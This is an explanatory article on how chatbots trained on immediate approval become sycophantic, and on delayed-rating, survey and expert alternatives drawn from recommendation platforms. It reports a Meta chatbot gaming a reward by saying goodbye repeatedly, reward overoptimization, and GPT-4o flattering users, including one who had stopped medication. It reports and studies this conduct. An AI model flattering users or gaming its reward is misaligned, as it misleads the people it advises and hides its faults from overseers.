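# Replacing short-term approval with long-term wellbeing signals in chatbot optimization

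## How chatbots come to be trained on immediate approval

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. People make many of these judgments as soon as they read an answer, as when a user taps a thumbs-up or a paid rater picks the better of two replies. This immediate approval is easy to collect, and for many requests it is a fair guide. Someone who asked for a shorter email, for example, can see at once whether the email got shorter. Immediate approval is a poorer guide to advice, whose value becomes clear only later, and training on it can reward sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that pleases the user but that the facts do not justify. Researchers and developers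 have therefore proposed training chatbots on other signals: ratings collected later, people's reports of how their lives are going, and the judgment of experts.

Suppose a woman with a salaried job wants to start a meal-kit business. Her plan assumes 400 subscribers within three months, but she hasn't sold any boxes, and her savings cover five months of rent. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks whether she should quit her job. The chatbot could flatter her by saying that the idea is original and that people who wait for certainty never start anything. Or it could tell her candidly that nothing in the plan supports the figure of 400, and that she should sell boxes at weekends and keep her job until she has paying customers. If it asks her to rate its answer immediately, she will know how the answer makes her feel but won't yet know how the business will do.

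### From a rating to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next the contractors ranked competing answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaced the contractors in this step because it can score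 far more answers than people could read.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

Reward models trained on comparisons usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

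P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores imply an even split among raters. If 60% of raters choose the flattering answer to the meal-kit question, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

A thumbs-up involves no comparison between replies, so the reward model only has to estimate the chance that a reply will get one. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), using the heart emoji that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the team raised the share to a tenth in a set of a million examples. They then trained a model to predict the reaction from the reply and up to ten turns of preceding conversation. The predicted probability became one of three rewards, alongside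 scores for helpfulness and safety.

Companies also use ratings, without training on them, to decide which version of a chatbot to release. In an A/B test, a company gives different finished versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the thumbs-ups, the side-by-side preferences or the number of people who come back. Training adjusts a model over thousands of steps and can produce habits that nobody designed, while an A/B test can only choose among a few candidates. But a flattering candidate can win the test, so a developer that removed the thumbs-up from its reward and kept it in its release decisions would still be selecting for approval. The same predictor can also serve both training and release decisions. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor's average scores tracked the actual change in heart reactions across ten model versions, with a correlation of 0.95,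 and they proposed using it to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions.

### Goodhart's law

The reward model's score is a proxy, a quantity that the developer can measure and optimize in place of what it wants. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading on the necessary scale would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human graders. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

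For the simplest kind of optimization, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − βd). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and d, the square root of a statistical distance called KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original behavior. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Collecting more ratings increases the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Taken at face value, that law means that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

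Both experiments concern the gap between a reward model and the ratings it imitates. There is also a gap between the ratings and what is good for the person who asked, which no number of ratings will close. A reward model that perfectly predicted the meal-kit founder's thumbs-up or thumbs-down would still predict only her rating, not whether the answer was good for her.

In Meta's heart-emoji trial, Han and colleagues tested two versions of a live chatbot on users, with at least a million prompts for each. They gave the heart predictor a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in the other, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%, while the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. Replies also became bubblier. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message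 to earn one. The more heavily optimized version gamed the measure by saying goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn for no reason.

The evidence on whether raters in general favour agreement is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a statistical model to relate raters' choices in a public preference dataset from the developer Anthropic to 23 features of the answers. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement and found a weaker pattern. In the same Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a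 margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement occurred where agreement was warranted. A worrying exception for a chatbot acting as an adviser was users' invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, although it was slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also traced inappropriate agreement to the grading instructions given to AI judges and to user profiles placed before a question, so better ratings would not remove all of it.

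Optimization can turn even a weak preference into a strong habit. In the usual mathematical account of RLHF, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is now the strength of the optimization. Suppose the chatbot has only the two answers to the meal-kit question, gives the flattering one 30% of the time before this training, and has a reward model built on the 60–40 split above. After training, it flatters 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5, and 96% at β = 10.

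In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that optimization increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing answers carry a larger average weight e^(βr) than correcting ones. They then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which a user leaned towards a wrong answer. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, stronger optimization made the chatbot less sycophantic, so the effect of optimization depends on which answers the ratings favour. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as always happens with a thumbs-up, because that person may share the misconception. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, since voters there judge replies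 to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other respects for the comparison to settle it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI revised GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the revision combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once and weights them against each other. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

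The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, but some of the in-house experts who try out each candidate by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people in over-the-top language. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' concerns, and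 has since called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly and powerfully. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction in future. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the restored version,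 from March, was itself one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

OpenAI published neither the weights nor an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward from the other changes, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown. The A/B test failed because it measured thumbs-ups, stated preferences and usage. Thumbs-up ratings had also helped to shape the model, so a fault in that signal was bound to look like success. Retention, the rate at which users return to a product, would not have given a warning either, because HH also came out ahead on that measure. The only people who noticed the problem before launch were assessing something other than whether users liked the model.

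### What flattering advice does to the person who takes it

The complaints about GPT-4o came from people who could see that they were being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people cannot see the flattery. They first gave 11 leading models 11,587 prompts, mostly requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

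Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them (804 and 801 people), participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Participants in all three experiments answered on seven-point scales.

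| Outcome, sycophantic against non-sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to apologize or repair | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They placed 6–9% more trust in the model and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling participants that the writer was an AI changed how far the replies swayed their judgment of the dispute.

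The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention to return. Cheng and colleagues did not track participants over the following weeks, so the study does not show whether they returned or apologized. It also compared approval with outright disapproval and had no neutral condition (readers tended to take neutral replies as approval), so the percentages do not show how far flattery moves people from where they would otherwise have stood. The experiments do establish a conflict between the measures. Ratings, trust and the intention to return all favoured the replies that left people less willing to mend a quarrel, so a developer that trained on any of them would be encouraging the wrong replies.

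### The proposed replacements

Each of the three main alternatives changes who gives the judgment, when they give it, or what it is about. A follow-up rating comes from the same user and concerns the earlier conversation, but it is given hours, days or weeks later. The meal-kit founder, for example, might say after two months whether the advice was good. In a variant called hindsight feedback, the rater first sees what followed from the advice. Reported wellbeing also comes from the user, usually through a standard questionnaire, but it concerns her mood or her life as a whole, and the questions need not mention the chatbot. Expert judgment comes from someone with relevant training, such as a small-business adviser in the founder's case, or from a model applying criteria that such people wrote. It concerns the answer itself and can arrive within minutes, before the founder has decided anything.

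## How video and social platforms turned surveys into ranking signals

Video and social platforms encountered the limits of immediate reactions years before chatbot developers did. Their recommendation systems score videos and posts to decide which ones each person sees. The scores that are easiest to obtain come from engagement, such as whether people click, how long they watch, and whether they tap "like." Several large platforms now also run item-level surveys, which ask people about a single video or post. They turn the answers into a ranking score, much as RLHF turns raters' choices into a reward.

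YouTube relied on clicks and then watchtime before it turned to surveys. In a 2021 post, Cristos Goodrow, an executive who had worked on YouTube's recommendations for more than a decade, wrote that the company learned in 2011 that people often clicked on videos without really watching them. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one video after another and find only people talking about the match in their bedrooms. In 2012, YouTube began to count watchtime, the time people spend on a video, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watchtime also included the nights when Goodrow had stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

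Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman told them that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction," which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. That year was also the company's deadline for reaching a billion hours of viewing a day. When a lawyer pressed Goodrow about that goal in a 2026 trial over social media addiction, he replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time," Dawn reported.

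### Valued watchtime

YouTube uses surveys to measure valued watchtime, which is the time viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and then asks why they gave a low or high rating.

Viewers don't rate most of the videos they watch, so a ranking system has to estimate the chance of a high rating. YouTube has not published a formula, and these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a viewer would watch 20 minutes of a celebrity-gossip compilation, with a 0.3 chance of rating it four or five stars, and 8 minutes of a cooking lesson, with a 0.9 chance. The compilation ranks higher by watchtime, but the lesson ranks higher by expected valued watchtime, with 7.2 minutes (8 × 0.9) against 6 (20 × 0.3).

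A longer video can still score higher. If the compilation's maker padded it to hold the viewer for 25 minutes, its score would rise to 7.5 and overtake the lesson's, even though the viewer would be no more likely to rate it highly. Multiplying minutes by satisfaction rewards padding less than plain watchtime did, but still rewards it.

### Asking a random sample

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, surveys its viewers. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, and the viewer can tap "satisfied," "dissatisfied" or "uncertain." Surveys interrupt people, so Kuaishou attaches them to only about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those. This yields less than one answer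 for every 10,000 views. By comparison, about one message in a thousand received a heart in Meta's chatbot data.

With a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask. Likes come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, and anyone who wants to promote a video can like it, but nobody can volunteer for a random survey. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) make this point in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using predicted survey answers.

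A sample described as random can still be skewed by what triggers the survey. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses people who swipe away at once. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta instead surveyed people regardless of whether they had watched, liked or skipped the video.

### Correcting for who answers

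People can ignore surveys, and those who answer differ from those who don't. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020) found that response rates and ratings rose together in survey data from a large recommendation system. Satisfied users were more likely to reply, so a simple average of the replies overstated how satisfied users were overall.

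Their remedy was inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by one divided by the probability that such a person would answer. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 regular viewers and 1,000 occasional ones. Ten percent of the regular viewers answer, and 80 of those 100 are satisfied. Only 2% of the occasional viewers answer, and 8 of those 20 are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%. After weighting, each regular viewer's answer counts for 10 people and each occasional viewer's for 50, and the rate drops to 60%.

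Traverse and colleagues trained one network to estimate both the rating and the chance of a reply. In live tests, ranking with the corrected predictions raised user satisfaction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the separate model TikTok uses to estimate the chance of a reply. One of that model's most important inputs is how many surveys the person has answered before. The correction helped most with reluctant respondents. For the satisfaction survey, accuracy measured by AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77 overall, but from 0.71 to 0.86 in the quarter of cases where a reply was least likely. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

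Those figures come from reluctant people who eventually answered, because predictions can't be checked for people who never answer. The weighting corrects only for differences the platform can observe. If two viewers have identical histories but the one who enjoyed the video is more likely to reply, the corrected average is still too high. The weighting also doesn't correct for careless answers, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may respond at random.

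### Predicting everyone else's answer

Because it gets so few answers, the platform trains a model to predict what each person would have said about each video. This model plays the same role as the reward model in RLHF. Meta uses a small model that takes the main ranking system's predictions as inputs, along with features of the user and the video. Bakhshi and colleagues used a simpler design, a logistic regression that treats answers of 4 and 5 as positive and 1 and 2 as negative. They dropped the neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate.

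A model that predicts survey answers mostly from predicted likes, comments and skips can pick up only the part of a person's opinion that shows in their behaviour. It has little basis for distinguishing someone who watches a video to the end and regrets it from someone who watches to the end and is glad. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers (0.2 squared). Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because errors partly cancel out over millions of choices, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person found a particular video worthwhile.

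At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues also found that the survey answers had little influence on training because behavioural data was so much more abundant. They gave the answers a small, separate set of parameters that the behavioural data could not alter. They then trained the main model to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones using direct preference optimization, a method that developers also use to train chatbots on pairs of responses. In a seven-day test on two parts of the app, the share of survey answers reporting satisfaction rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

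### Adding the prediction to the score and checking it

TikTok combines its predictions by simple addition:

final score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + other scores

Each p is the predicted probability of a particular survey answer, and each w is the weight TikTok gives it. The other scores are predictions of likes, follows and so on. The heart-emoji reward in Meta's chatbot trial had the same form, so a developer could replace it with a survey prediction with little extra engineering.

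Bakhshi and colleagues were more cautious and left most scores alone. Where p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, they changed a video's score as follows:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β(0.38 − p)
- otherwise, change nothing

They chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would deserve the bonus. For the lower threshold they accepted 60%, so about four in ten demotions would be mistakes.

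YouTube checks its model by comparing its predictions with survey responses kept out of the training data. Once the model is live, the ranking system will favour videos that the model overrates. Continuing to survey people about those videos shows how large the gap between predictions and real opinions has become. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of gap for reward models.

Chatbot training is likely to open the gap faster. A recommendation system chooses among existing videos, and creators take time to adapt to what ranks well. RLHF changes the chatbot's answers directly, as with the chatbot that learned to keep saying goodbye. A survey model good enough to rank videos might therefore fail as a training reward.

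Testing a model on held-back answers also can't show whether the survey measures the right thing. Goodrow conceded that someone might be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw reported that loyal fans of troubling channels tend to give glowing survey responses, and quoted the Stanford researcher Becca Lewis as saying that "people are preaching to the choir." Viewers also coordinated to submit dislikes and negative survey responses. A model that predicted these answers perfectly would recommend flat-Earth videos to people who believe them, much as a chatbot trained on approval agrees with a user's mistake. YouTube responded by letting other judgments overrule satisfaction. It trains classifiers on the ratings of human evaluators, including doctors and other experts for some topics, and demotes videos that the classifiers identify as misleading, however much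 viewers like them.

### Meta's interest survey

The most complete recent results come from Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video feed. In January 2026, Meta described a model trained on answers to a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which randomly chosen viewers answer on a scale of 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to account for sampling and nonresponse and converts them to yes or no before training.

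The new model correctly predicted viewers' answers 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the previous method, which used a set of rules to guess interests. Precision, the share of videos marked as a match that viewers also called a match, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, so viewers still disagreed with more than a third of the new model's matches.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The better ratings show that the predictions held up in live use, which is impressive given how few people answer the surveys. But the ratings come from the same question that Meta trained the model on, and surveys are supposed to measure what engagement misses. Matching someone's interests is also a modest goal, since a person trying to stop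 gambling might truthfully say that a betting video matched their interests a great deal.

### How the wording changes the answer

Platforms at the 2024 workshop had often found that similar survey questions produced very different results. Asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry, and the same is true of asking whether you like a post and whether it is good for the world. A developer surveying chatbot users would have to choose among such wordings, and the choice could matter as much as any part of the training method.

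Rating scales cause problems too. Several participants said that it is hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time," a question that Facebook and Instagram have both used, is easy to agree with and barely separates somewhat worthwhile videos from very worthwhile ones. YouTube at one point tried a scale with one negative option and four positive ones: "not good," "good," "very good," "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding." Bunched ratings would be a particular problem for valued watchtime, because if nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, nearly every minute counts as valued and the measure becomes almost the same as plain watchtime.

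Even an imprecise survey question can improve ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook hadn't asked users to identify misinformation, but their answers correlated with it closely enough to help.

### When a better feed costs usage

Making a feed less compelling may reduce usage, at least at first, and the platform must then decide whether to keep the change. YouTube faced this choice when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. After three weeks, watchtime was down by 0.5%. After three months, it had risen above that of a comparison group without the change, according to Goodrow's account, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. In its own post, YouTube mentions only the later result, a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months.

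Facebook saw the same reversal when it gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that push down clickbait and similar material. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

Both companies tested quality scores rather than survey answers, but the same timing applies to any signal that gives up a quick reward for a slower one. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after a one- or two-week experiment, and in that time YouTube would have seen only the loss.

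In its best-known survey experiment, in 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world." Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that users were more likely to rate posts with a large audience "bad for the world," which alarmed some employees. A team trained a model to predict which posts would get that rating, and demoted them. People then saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary.

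So the team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. They did not report how long the first test ran, so we cannot tell whether sessions would have recovered as YouTube's watchtime did.

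The survey had worked in that it identified posts users themselves thought harmful, and the model could find more of them. But once usage fell, Facebook was willing to give the survey only limited weight. A chatbot developer that adds a satisfaction survey to its reward will also have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Questions that predict return

Platforms have reasons to prefer surveys that never force this choice. Yu and colleagues recommend TikTok's satisfaction survey partly because the share of "like" answers correlates strongly with the number of daily users. Li and colleagues validated Kuaishou's question by checking that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

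Bakhshi and colleagues extended this reasoning by writing a question about retention. They compared it with two established questions, asking each to separate samples of viewers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They then tested whether the answers helped predict whether viewers would return the next day, beyond what a model could already predict from 28 days of behaviour and other data.

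| Answer added to the model | Responses | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. In a 14-day live test, ranking by predicted answers to it raised sessions per user by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error almost as large (0.026). The effects on complaints were clearer, with reported content falling by 1.36 points and "not interested" taps by 2.6, so people seem to have received fewer videos they disliked.

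People who say they will come back unsurprisingly tend to do so, but this is little evidence of whether coming back is good for them. Someone with a compulsive habit could honestly answer "very likely." In a 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues described the question as capturing longer-term intentions and suggested that such feedback could align systems with users' long-term interests. In the published version, they describe the answers only as a guide to near-term return and state that the results do not establish longer-run value for users.

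The other two rows of the table are more troubling. Whether a video was worth someone's time is arguably closer to what that person cares about, yet the answer didn't improve the prediction of whether they would return. A company that kept only the questions that predicted return would drop this one. Its survey would then be a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, and that outcome would be retention rather than any benefit to the user. Meta has kept its interest question and reports that ranking by the answers improved retention. The two findings are compatible, because an answer can fail to predict whether one person returns tomorrow while a feed built on millions of such answers still brings more people back.

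For chatbots, a survey designed to predict whether users come back would probably have favoured flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, and users who tested HH, the candidate version behind the GPT-4o update, were more likely to return.

### Answers given straight after viewing

Almost all of these surveys question people during or just after viewing. Kuaishou asks while the video is still playing. Meta asks about a video the person has just seen, and Bakhshi and colleagues chose this timing so that viewers would answer while the experience and their emotional response were fresh. YouTube tells creators that its recommendation system aims to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" and lists surveys among its primary signals, but those surveys ask people to rate individual videos they have watched. By the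 definitions used here, most of the answers are immediate approval signals. Unlike with a thumbs-up, the platform chooses whom to ask, words the question and corrects for people who don't respond.

There are a few exceptions. Traverse and colleagues describe surveys about items people consumed "in the recent past." Some platforms ask about a whole session when the person next opens the app, and Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users which problems, such as bullying, they had encountered in the past seven days. Platforms have mostly used these user-level surveys to evaluate changes, because they can't tell from an answer about a week of browsing which post was responsible, and because ranking changes have seldom measurably affected answers to broader questions about wellbeing.

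The delay hardly matters for a comedy clip, since the viewer already knows whether it was funny. It matters more for instruction, because a cooking lesson can look excellent until someone tries the recipe. Asking the meal-kit founder the same evening whether the chatbot's answer was worth her time would have the same problem as asking for a thumbs-up, because she might not yet know whether the advice worked.

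## Asking users again after they have acted

A developer might collect a follow-up rating by messaging the meal-kit founder two months after her conversation, showing her the chatbot's reply to her question again, and asking what she did and what she now thinks of the advice.

Hospitals face a similar choice about when to survey patients. *The association between survey timing and patient-reported experiences with hospitals* reports that most studies of survey timing found poorer ratings when patients answered longer after their treatment. It also describes earlier research in which satisfaction right after a visit depended partly on how the patient and doctor had interacted, while satisfaction two weeks or three months later depended partly on whether the symptoms had improved. Later ratings of a chatbot may likewise depend less on its manner and more on its usefulness.

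### The parts of a follow-up prompt

The developer first has to choose which conversations to ask about. Someone who wanted a shorter email won't learn anything more later about how good the answer was, so a second question would waste her time. Conversations about jobs, health, money, travel or other people are better candidates, and a classifier can identify them.

The follow-up prompt has to show users the original exchange, because few will remember exactly what a chatbot told them after several weeks and dozens of other conversations. Showing them their earlier rating as well is riskier, because they may repeat it just to be consistent. A designer could collect the new rating before revealing the old one. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of a browser extension that alerts chatbot users to risks, the follow-up survey told each participant whether their trust in chatbots had risen,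 fallen or stayed the same between the first and second weeks. It then asked what they had in mind when they gave the second rating, and whether that rating reflected the chatbot, the extension or both.

The user also needs to say whether she followed all, part or none of the advice. Without that, the developer can't tell a founder who quit her job on the chatbot's advice from one who ignored it but still likes how it sounded. Finally, the system has to store the new rating with the exact reply and the model version that wrote it, so a reward model can learn which replies people still value later.

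### A timer or an event

The simplest schedule is to ask everyone again after the same delay. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a single chatbot session with a follow-up survey seven days later. On the day of the session, 61.7% of the chatbot group said they had experienced a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group. Among those who answered a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. Both groups answered on the same schedule, so the passage of time can't explain the gap between them. But one delay won't suit every kind of question, because users can judge a recipe the same day but may need a year to judge a business plan.

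The alternative is to wait for a sign that the user has acted. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a Chrome extension called BITE that does this. A language model checks whether each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping, homework or relationships. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the conversation on five-point scales. BITE then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail for one on the same topic with similar wording. A hotel confirmation, for example, might match an earlier conversation about where to stay. A match triggers a second prompt, which shows the original exchange and asks whether it influenced the user's decision and whether she would now rate it differently.

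BITE measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either, and it requires a result above 0.5. A 150-word confirmation email can't pass this test against a conversation containing 400 different words. Even if every word of the email appears in the conversation, the result can't exceed 150/400, or 0.375. The topic classifier also makes mistakes, and was right 77% of the time on a public set of everyday conversations.

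Better matching would fix those faults, but using events as triggers has two others. A booking confirmation shows that someone has made a decision, but it usually arrives before she can know how the decision turned out. An event trigger also misses people who decide against acting. If the founder takes the candid advice and keeps her job, there will be no email to trigger a follow-up. A developer could reduce this second problem by adding a timer that triggers a follow-up when no event has occurred after a conversation.

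### What happened in the BITE study

Eight people aged 18 to 34, five of them students, used BITE for two weeks. Each received $40, plus bonuses that could bring the total to $100. The extension captured 182 conversations, 71 of which had both an initial and a follow-up rating. The second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first (median 47.9), which is surprisingly regular for prompts that depend on when a related email arrives. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, followed by shopping (9.6%), productivity (7%) and travel (5.8%). Conversations about relationships and careers, where later consequences matter most, were rarer still.

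| What participants rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five averages became less favorable to the chatbot. Only the change in trust was statistically significant at the conventional threshold (p < 0.05), meaning that a shift at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if ratings had no real tendency to change.

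In interviews, participants gave several reasons for changing their minds, and some had tried the advice. One cooked from a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to understand the confusing parts, and found the meal disappointing (though this conversation was not rated through BITE). Another followed most of a travel itinerary and found it useful for narrowing down options but unreliable on hotel prices.

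Others had checked the answer against another source. An estate agent, relying on ChatGPT, emailed colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, and one of them explained that the policy no longer existed. Checking could also improve ratings. One participant read several papers after discussing a school project with the chatbot, then raised its scores for relevance and accuracy.

The study itself prompted some of the rethinking. One participant said the repeated questions made them notice how affirming the chatbot was, and they decided not to take its praise too seriously. That may be a healthy reaction, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because people who aren't surveyed might not become more critical. The follow-up prompt also asked directly whether participants would change their rating, which may have encouraged them to do so.

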